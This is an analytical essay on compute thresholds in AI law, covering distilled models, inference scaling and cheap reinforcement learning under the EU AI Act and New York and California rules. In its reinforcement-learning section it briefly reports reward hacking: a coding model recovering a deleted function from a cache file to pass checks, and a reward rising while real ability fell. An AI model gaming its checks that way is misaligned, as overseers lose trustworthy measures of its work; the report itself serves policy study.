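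The Act's duties applied only to "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's frontier model for $6 million would have owned a frontier model but had no duties. The clause therefore mainly covered student models that the biggest companies trained in-house. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the $5 million test among the criteria for a large developer. The bill that passed used that test to define a frontier model, although an early print did use a $5 million figure to define large developers.

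In March 2026 an amendment replaced the whole article, and the new definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators took the definition almost word for word from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final law leaves out distilled models.

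Hochul's stated reasons were general. In her signing memo, she complained of broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that she also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California. She first offered a near copy of California's law, and the sponsors then bargained some provisions back, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). That article doesn't mention distillation among the sponsors' wins and losses. The clause seems to have disappeared because California had nothing like it. None of these accounts reports anyone arguing that distilled models were safe or that the clause was unworkable.

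### Five harder cases

The invented case is simple because it has only one teacher, and everyone knows that teacher's size and training compute. The next table gives the main result of each rule in harder cases.

| Rule | Unreleased teacher | Another company's teacher | Chain of students | Fifty students of one teacher | Web text written by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | No effect | No effect | Each student counts alone | Each student counts alone | No effect |
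| Add data production | Works from in-house records | Requires the teacher's size | Includes only the last link | Unclear whether to divide the total | Requires an exception |
| Add the teacher's whole training | Works if the developer discloses it | Requires a figure few companies publish | Must include earlier teachers | Repeats the teacher's total fifty times | Impossible to calculate |
| Cover students of covered teachers | Works if release is irrelevant | Requires a yes or no | Must extend to later students | Creates fifty covered models | Could cover nearly every new model |
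| Tenfold lower threshold | Requires only the fact of distillation | Requires only the fact of distillation | Same threshold at every link | Each student counts alone | Could apply to nearly every new model |
| Covered teacher and a minimum cost | Works if release is irrelevant | Requires a yes or no | Stopped after one link in New York | Excludes the cheap students | Could cover every expensive new model |

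### Unreleased teachers

A company may train a very large model, find it too expensive to offer to customers, and sell only the students. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "Incognito". They would still cover its students, but note that this depends on whether regulators verify compute reports and look for unreleased models. The law also has to define a covered teacher by its training compute. If "covered" meant a model that already carries legal duties, an unreleased teacher might not qualify, so its students might not either.

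It is debatable whether the EU AI Act's duties apply to such a teacher. They apply to models on the EU market, but the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A teacher seems to fit that description if the student couldn't exist without it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a company could describe teaching as research and development. Recital 97, which the EU AI Office quoted in its draft, favours coverage because it states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, given their potential harm.

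Counting the compute used to generate the training data avoids this question. The developer can estimate it from the teacher's size and the amount of text the teacher generated, both of which it knows, and the total is the same whether or not customers can use the teacher.

In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The state could therefore learn of an unreleased teacher but receive no report on the student that the public uses. The 2025 version of the law also required developers to describe how they tested whether a frontier model could help create another one in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no equivalent requirement.

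### Another company's teacher

A provider that trains on a rival's outputs can often give only a wide range for the compute used to produce them. If it collected 5 trillion tokens from a model with between 100 billion and one trillion active parameters, producing them took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Office's draft guidelines addressed this problem by letting providers make reasonable estimates and document their method. The final guidelines have only the general 30% margin of error, which a provider could hardly claim to meet honestly with a tenfold range.

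This uncertainty rarely affects the result, because companies tend to collect far less text. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, had reported distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Generating ten billion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter teacher would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. An error of a factor of ten in the provider's estimate would seldom move a student model across the threshold.

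To count all of the teacher's training compute, the provider would need a figure that leading American companies generally keep secret. Under the covered-teacher rule, it would only need to check whether the teacher is on the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act obliges the Commission to publish. This works for a company with a licence to use the teacher's outputs. A company that collected them through false accounts is unlikely to declare it, and the teacher's owner might identify the accounts but not know which model was trained on the outputs.

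The guidelines also say that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Distillation leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged, so it probably isn't a modification of the teacher. Even if it were, the threshold would be a third of this teacher's compute, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student's own training took far less.

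### Tracing synthetic data

Industry argues that data production shouldn't be counted because developers can't trace synthetic data to a final model. A large company constantly uses several models to generate text. Its staff filter the text, have other models rewrite it, and add it to shared collections used to train many later models. The company may have no record of which computation produced a particular sentence in a training set.

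But a compute count needs only totals, which are much easier to keep. For each collection, the company has to record which model generated the text and how many tokens it generated, including those the company later discarded. The company can also start with a ceiling on the teacher's compute. In the invented case, each token from the teacher takes 800 billion operations. If all the company's teachers of that size generated fewer than 12 trillion tokens for training over the relevant period, the student is below 10^25 FLOP. The company needs more detailed records only if the ceiling is above the threshold.

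The teacher's compute is hard to count when several models share a collection of generated data. If the student trains on a tenth of the collection and other models use the rest, counting all of it towards this student seems excessive, because the developer did not discard the other nine tenths. The guidelines give no method for dividing it. Bought data is harder still, because the buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The EU AI Office acknowledged that problem in its draft and was willing to accept estimates. These difficulties justify some tolerance in the figures, but not leaving out data production altogether, especially when a company generated the text itself.

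### Chains and families of students

Companies often train small models on the outputs of models that were students themselves. Suppose the student from the selective version, whose count is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, generates 5 trillion tokens to train a second student of the same size. Generating them takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP and training the second student takes 2.4 × 10^23, for a total of 3.2 × 10^23. Under the EU guidelines, the second student's provider may leave out the 1.6 × 10^25 that the original teacher used to generate text, because it belongs to the training of a parent model. The second student therefore has one-fiftieth of the first student's count but may keep much of its ability.

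New York's clause had the same limit, covering students of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not students of those students. A rule that followed the chain further would need a stopping point, because the link to the original teacher could become trivial after several generations. A presumption that providers can rebut with test results would work here too.

When one teacher has many students, regulators must decide whether to divide its compute among them. Dividing the teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP among fifty students gives 9.6 × 10^23 each. Adding a student's own training brings its total to 1.2 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, and a fifty-first student would lower the total for all the others. Division would make sense for measuring how much computation the company used. A screen for capability should count the teacher's full compute toward each student, because a student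 doesn't learn less when its teacher has other students. The same reasoning applies to training data that all fifty share.

Full attribution would give the regulator fifty more models to supervise, but Erben and colleagues wanted the EU threshold to select 10 to 20 in all. The broad reading of paragraph 23 would help here because it treats a company's students as part of the teacher's lifecycle. The company could then manage their risks together and concentrate on how each student differs. It would still need to test separately any student whose refusals or filters differ from the teacher's.

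### Text already on the web

Language models now produce a good deal of the text on the web, and most developers train on web text. Without some exception for this text, almost every new model would count as a student of every popular chatbot. No developer could calculate the compute behind the text, and a rule covering every student of a covered teacher would apply to nearly all new models.

The European Commission makes an exception for public synthetic data because providers may be unable to recognise it. That is a good reason to exclude stray text on web pages, but a weaker one to exclude labelled collections of model-written examples, which researchers often publish for reuse. Anyone who downloads such a collection can see that a model wrote it, and often which model.

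In the selective version, the student's count is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the training text is private. If the same text is public, the count drops to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, although the student would learn the same things. The guidelines don't specify who must have published the text, or when. A narrower exception could cover only text that the provider neither generated nor could reasonably recognise as synthetic. Providers would then estimate the computation behind labelled collections, as the April draft let them do for third-party data, and could still ignore model-written text on ordinary web pages.

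## Models that gain ability from compute at the time of use

Under the EU rule, the computation a teacher model uses to generate private training examples counts towards the student model's total, but the computation it uses to answer customers does not count towards any model's total. Yet models often do better on a task when they use more computation, so the same model can be mediocre or excellent depending on how much computation its user allows.

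### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to improve a model's abilities with compute at the time of use is to let it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It predicts each token from the text it has already written, so it can divide a problem into parts, build on earlier results and correct mistakes. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with a chart of its scores on the AIME mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), about a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. The factor is approximate because the chart's compute axis has no numbers.

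Long reasoning takes somewhat more than two operations per parameter for each token, because the model also compares each new token with the text so far. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a term for these comparisons that grows with the length of the text.

A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and pick one answer. If a test can separate right answers from wrong ones, the user keeps one that passes. Otherwise, another model can score the answers, or the user can take the most common one, as DeepSeek did with its 7-billion-parameter student.

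Selection can also start before an attempt is complete. A checker, which may be an ordinary program or another model, scores partial solutions, and the search continues from the most promising ones. Game programs gain a great deal from this. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the fully trained Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with search. With a gap that large, the version without search would almost never beat the other. Both versions had the same parameters and training compute.

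Language models can benefit from similar methods. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its own candidate solutions into better ones. This method let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A model that small would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

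Developers can also run a model as a team of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading the results before it takes the next step. In a team, one agent may divide up the work while others attempt the parts or check the finished work. Agents can share partial results, unlike models making separate attempts, but each agent reads and writes its own text, so the compute needed grows with the size of the team.

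### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. With p = 1%, ten attempts give about 10%, 100 attempts give 63%, and 300 give 95%. A model that nearly always fails could therefore be quite reliable for someone who can pay for 300 attempts.

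The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. An average success rate of 1% might instead mean that the model has a 2% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 87% of the first half, or 43% of all the problems. No number of attempts would bring the total above 50%.

Someone also has to identify a right answer. A user who picks one of the 100 answers at random is still right only 1% of the time, and voting is unlikely to help when only one answer in a hundred is right. An imperfect checker helps, but its errors limit how often the user ends up with a right answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. Right answers make up 1% of all attempts and wrongly accepted ones another 0.99%, so about half of the accepted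 answers are wrong. With 100 attempts, the user gets a right answer about 44% of the time, and more attempts can't raise this much above 50%.

Repeated attempts therefore work best where checking is easy and reliable. A program can confirm a formal proof or run code against its tests, but most medical advice has no comparable check.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to find the solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that the company published on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for example by producing infinite speeds.

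The agents' combined working time was about a century. Running a model does not change its parameters, so its training-compute count is the same whether one agent works for a minute or 10,000 work for most of a week.

The run might also have used little compute by the standards of training. If each agent used a model with 100 billion active parameters and processed 50 tokens a second (both figures are invented), the whole run would have taken about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU threshold.

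The model was probably large enough that the EU screen would flag it anyway, and 10,000 copies of a much weaker model might have found nothing. Live Science reported a dispute over who deserves credit for the method, so the agents may not have come up with the key idea.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

Researchers estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute by finding models that reach the same score with different amounts of each. They usually report the results in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

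In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson made an influential early estimate of how far training and inference compute can replace each other. They compared published results for five techniques, including repeated attempts, tree search and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could cut either training or inference compute by around a factor of ten, in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. With AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind, about thirty times more inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. For tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, they thought that a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

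In 2024, Brown and colleagues studied repeated attempts on a larger scale. Pistillo and Villalobos plot the Brown team's results for a programming test, where using a thousand times more inference compute improved performance as much as increasing training compute somewhat more than a hundredfold. This rate and the one for AlphaCode both come from programming, where tests can identify a working answer.

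*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate that covers reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by the models' training compute and by the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow of the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute. The team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That ceiling would achieve little if inference could replace training without limit.

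Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a factor of 25. But the two token counts differ only by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in operations may be even smaller, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and does less computation per token. If the smaller model had a third as many parameters, 14 times the tokens would take only about five times the operations.

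The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the groups contain models of different ages and designs. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the analysis leaves out methods that generate several attempts and select among them, which are among the most effective uses of inference compute when there is a good way to check the answers.

Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, it scored higher than the smaller model at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. So there is probably no single rate at which extra tokens substitute for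 training compute, even for two closely related models.

A small increase in compute at the time of use can reverse the ranking of two models. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Scores at different token budgets

Evaluators can get around some of these problems by keeping the model fixed and changing only its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this for up to 12 models on seven tests. The team, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave the models much larger budgets than usual, replaced old text with summaries when it grew too long, and allowed repeated submissions. In half of the runs on the five tests outside cybersecurity, they also told the models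 whether each submission was correct.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
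| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in the two software tests are weak evidence of a limit, because their usual budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as big. HealthBench is more informative, since a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

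Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't. The second figure overstates the practical gain, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A user without an answer key wouldn't know which submission to keep.

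Hacking tests show larger effects. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

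AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. *More compute, more capability* reports that this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models when the token budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model can't do them.

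A model that runs out of tokens wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Its success rate barely changed as the budget grew, so it seems to have used up its tokens without making progress.

### Ord's argument and the replies

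Ord first presented his case against training thresholds in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Thresholds depend on a close relationship between training compute and capability. If inference compute also raises capability, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. Ord suggested a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

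For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That level of training compute would exceed both the European and the American thresholds, but the model's actual training compute is below them. Few users could afford this much inference for every task, but someone with a few important tasks might use an even higher multiple.

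Ruiloba Portilla thinks the evidence slightly weakens this example. The two agree almost exactly on how much inference compute can replace training compute, since using 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one of training is the same rate as using one to replace about 0.7. But they disagree about the range over which this rate holds. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise describes the trade-off as limited to a certain range, often a few orders of magnitude.

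Even over a limited range, extra inference compute can let a model below a training-compute threshold perform like one above it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most abilities, increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude improves performance about as much as increasing training compute by two, after which gains usually stop. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, it would need only 25 times the usual inference compute to match a model trained at the EU threshold.

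The point where gains stop also moves as methods improve. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens a model could use productively had generally grown over time. AISI noticed a change in hacking test results around November 2025. Many earlier models had soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from errors, but newer ones could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

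Another reply is that inference is expensive because users pay for it with every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that this could make it uneconomic to rely on inference to keep a model below a threshold. The cost is an obstacle to mass use, but it matters much less to someone who needs one success, since AISI's runs cost an average of only $10 each.

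The cost of a given level of capability is also falling, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to a February 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Part of the decline comes from distillation and other ways of improving small models, not just from cheaper computing.

The strongest reason to keep training thresholds is that better models seem to benefit most from extra inference. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large inference budgets, both by solving harder problems and by succeeding more consistently. If the same is true of models with more training compute, those with the most will generally stay ahead when everyone spends more on inference. Ord gives weight to this in his October 2025 report, concluding that inference scaling "complicates"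 training thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them.

However, newer models don't necessarily have more training compute. Their developers may also have trained them better to reason at length, which can take relatively little computation. In the gpt-oss comparison, which separates age from training compute, the larger model's advantage varied greatly from test to test. Even if the ranking of models never changed, a model below the threshold could still become dangerous in absolute terms. If it could break into a power company's network, that would concern a regulator even if a larger model could do it faster.

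### Inference inside training

When a developer has a model make 64 attempts at a problem and gives the best answer to a customer, a training screen does not count the compute used for any of them. The EU count would include the compute for all 64 attempts if the developer instead kept that answer private and trained a model on it.

Training can make a temporary gain from extra inference permanent. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains the model to produce answers of that quality directly, and then starts again with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It achieved its rating of 3,055 without search by training on millions of games in which it had used search to choose every move.

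It isn't clear that the cycle works as well for language models. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no company had been seen to use it successfully for them, and warned that it might stop producing gains early or require ever larger models. Ruiloba Portilla notes that generating long reasoning examples has since become much cheaper, so the conditions for the cycle now exist, but found no direct evidence that companies are using it.

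This use of inference is easier for regulators to handle because the developer controls it and can record it, and the EU count already includes most of it. The remaining gap is inference after release.

### Proposed rules for counting inference

No threshold regime currently covers that gap. *Beyond Training* bases this finding on a survey of three regimes. Only the EU AI Act is a law in force; the others are the revoked American executive order and a non-statutory British code. The survey leaves out California and New York, but their definitions also refer only to training.

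The EU does take inference into account after the initial screen. According to Ord, the Code of Practice, which details the duties for the most advanced models, requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. A flagged model should therefore get a more realistic test, but an unflagged model gets no such test, however much it would gain from extra inference.

The most obvious rule, adding the operations used in inference to the training count, would mainly measure how much a model is used. With the invented model size and speed used above, the Navier–Stokes run would add only 3 × 10^22 FLOP to its model's total, too little to matter. But Llama 3 405B would pass 10^25 FLOP through use alone after about 12 billion exchanges of a thousand tokens each, even if users asked only for routine things such as recipes.

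Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting a model's extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. If that amount would have taken the model over the training threshold, they propose that the law treat it as over. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP of inference compute per request, but its developer uses 10^15 FLOP. They describe this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute, which brings the model to the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP of training.

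The increase from 10^11 to 10^15 is actually four orders of magnitude. The mistake may not change the result, because by the paper's estimates most gains stop after two or three. It would matter for mathematics and programming, where by the same estimates gains continue for five or six orders of magnitude and replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute.

A more serious problem is that the starting figure is unrealistically low. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, if sized to make the best use of that compute, has about 90 billion parameters and uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The "normal" request in the example is therefore shorter than one token. The enlarged request, at 10^15 FLOP, is about 5,600 tokens long, close to the average length of the examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Applied literally, the rule would put almost any reasoning model of this size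 over the EU threshold the first time someone asked it a hard question. A workable rule would need a more realistic baseline, which regulators would have to keep revising as typical answers grew longer.

Any conversion also depends on the task. A user might gain the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in training compute on a programming problem and nothing on a medical one. If the law used the rate for programming, regulators would have to consider models with very little training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that hundreds of models are above 10^23 FLOP and even more are above 10^22, too many for regulators to monitor easily.

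Ord's alternative is to keep a high threshold for ordinary models, such as 10^26 FLOP, and set a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. The lower threshold would cover R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. V3, the model R1 came from, is at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP but would fall under the higher threshold, so it would not be flagged. The distinction is sensible because R1 gains far more from long reasoning. The developer also knows before release how it trained the model, so nobody has to predict what users will do.

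The drawback is that developers now routinely train language models to reason, so the lower threshold could soon become the normal one. If the EU kept Ord's hundredfold gap, its lower threshold would be 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose. A smaller gap would avoid this but miss more models. The rule would also miss a model that had no special training but whose users relied on repeated attempts and a good checker. Ord concedes that the rule would be more complex and would blur a line that is now clear.

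A regulator could instead test what a model can do with a stated amount of inference compute. Goemans and colleagues favour choosing the amount by asking what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. AISI recommends reporting results at several amounts of compute and is trying to work out how much is needed for a low score to be informative. Such tests would measure the relevant ability directly, but they can only begin once the model exists.

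### A property of the use

A problem for all these rules is that users choose the amount of inference after the model's release. A model's training total is fixed unless somebody trains it further, but its users may use a thousand tokens for one task and a billion for another. Ord says that including inference in a threshold would shift regulation from dangerous objects, which current thresholds cover, to dangerous uses.

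For a model that runs only on its developer's service, the law could use the largest amount of inference the service allows for one request, which is a definite figure that the developer controls. But a customer can send the same request a hundred times, from several accounts if necessary, and select the best answer on their own computer. A model with published parameters has no maximum, since anyone can run it for as long as they can pay for the hardware.

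Regulators could turn to the companies that run models or rent out computers. *Beyond Training* lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen of them could build on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. Inference is harder to spot than training because, as Ord notes, operators can spread it across many data centres. A cloud company might see that a customer was running thousands of agents but be unable to tell whether they were testing software or looking for ways to break into it.

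The curve relating a model's performance to its inference compute is the closest thing the model has to a fixed property. Regulators who need a single number for a screen have to pick a point on that curve, and so decide whose budget matters. A model might be harmless with the $100 that a hobbyist would spend and dangerous with the $1 million available to a criminal group. If regulators assume the larger budget, they will flag many more models, including some that almost nobody will run with that much compute.

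The amount of ability a model gains from compute at the time of use can also change after release. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers can't foresee every way others will run their models, and that better methods spread freely once someone finds them. A new search method could therefore suddenly make an existing model dangerous. The EU requires providers to keep their compute totals up to date throughout a model's life, but the provider of that model would have nothing to report, because its total would not have changed since release.

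## Cheap reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning counts toward a model's training compute in both the EU and California, unlike inference after release. But a developer can use it to greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming while adding only a few per cent to that compute, so the change will barely show in a screen that compares totals.

### How a model learns from checked attempts

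Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeek-R1* sets out in detail. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a checker gives each one a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

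A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer *i*, and A_i is its "advantage". If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Training then moves on to new questions. Each step in R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions, or 512 answers.

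Reinforcement learning does not require examples of how to solve a problem. DeepSeek rewarded its model only for correct final answers and for responses in the required format. Even so, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training, as the model learned to recheck its work.

If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore needs questions that it sometimes gets right, which is one reason why, as Epoch AI points out, the method works much better on a strong base model.

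As the model improves, the developer has to find harder problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this for its own programming model. An agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer 2.5 sometimes found workarounds, and in one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

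DeepSeek had a similar problem when it used a trained model as the checker. In one run, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used only fixed rules and tests to check mathematics and code.

### The compute behind R1-Zero

The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers report that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, using a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. DeepSeek reports a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Part of the difference comes from the later steps, since DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after about 8,200 steps and the score jumped.

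The figure of a fifth goes back to an estimate that Epoch AI made in January 2025, before DeepSeek had disclosed the size of its batches. Epoch AI took the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. It put the average answer at 4,000 tokens and the cost at eight operations per active parameter for each token:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

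Epoch AI called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty, and its figure turned out to be far too high. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step, for a total of about 5.3 million, a hundredth of the number in Epoch AI's estimate. If they averaged between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, the same formula gives roughly 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% to 0.5% of pre-training compute.

DeepSeek's hardware figures give a somewhat higher share. The run took 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.8% of the about 2.66 million used for pre-training. Its share of FLOP is probably smaller, because chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when pre-training. If the chips ran at 5% to 20% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the run took 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% to 2% of pre-training.

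The true share was probably around 1%, and a fifth is much too high. That puts R1's total at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 4 × 10^24 implied by Epoch AI's estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, all the stages that turned V3's base model into R1 would cost $294,000.

The share is small because R1-Zero trained on tens of billions of tokens of its own writing, while pre-training had used 14.8 trillion tokens. The gains were large but uneven. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, but soon levelled off on the easiest three. It beat the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%, but scored only 46.6% to R1's 83.3% on a test of following instructions. Neither model improved much at software engineering, because the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it.

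### Smaller runs on open models

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 47% on AIME, also took little compute. The run would have taken about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the model's pre-training compute, even if all of its roughly five million answers had been as long as the settings allowed.

In February 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released DeepScaleR, which it made by further training the smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters. The training took 3,800 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100s, cost around $4,500, and raised the model's AIME score from about 29% to 43%. At the chips' peak speed, which no real run reaches, this would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Pre-training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the extra training added less than 3% to the total.

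Part of the gain in such runs comes from the model learning to write longer answers, so some of it requires users to run more inference compute. DeepScaleR also started from a model that had already learned to reason from R1. Its low cost is therefore a fair guide to what a small team can add to a good open model, but not to what developing the same ability without one would take.

### Creating ability or drawing it out

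Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models by letting each try a problem many times. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. They also found that distillation could add new ways of reasoning.

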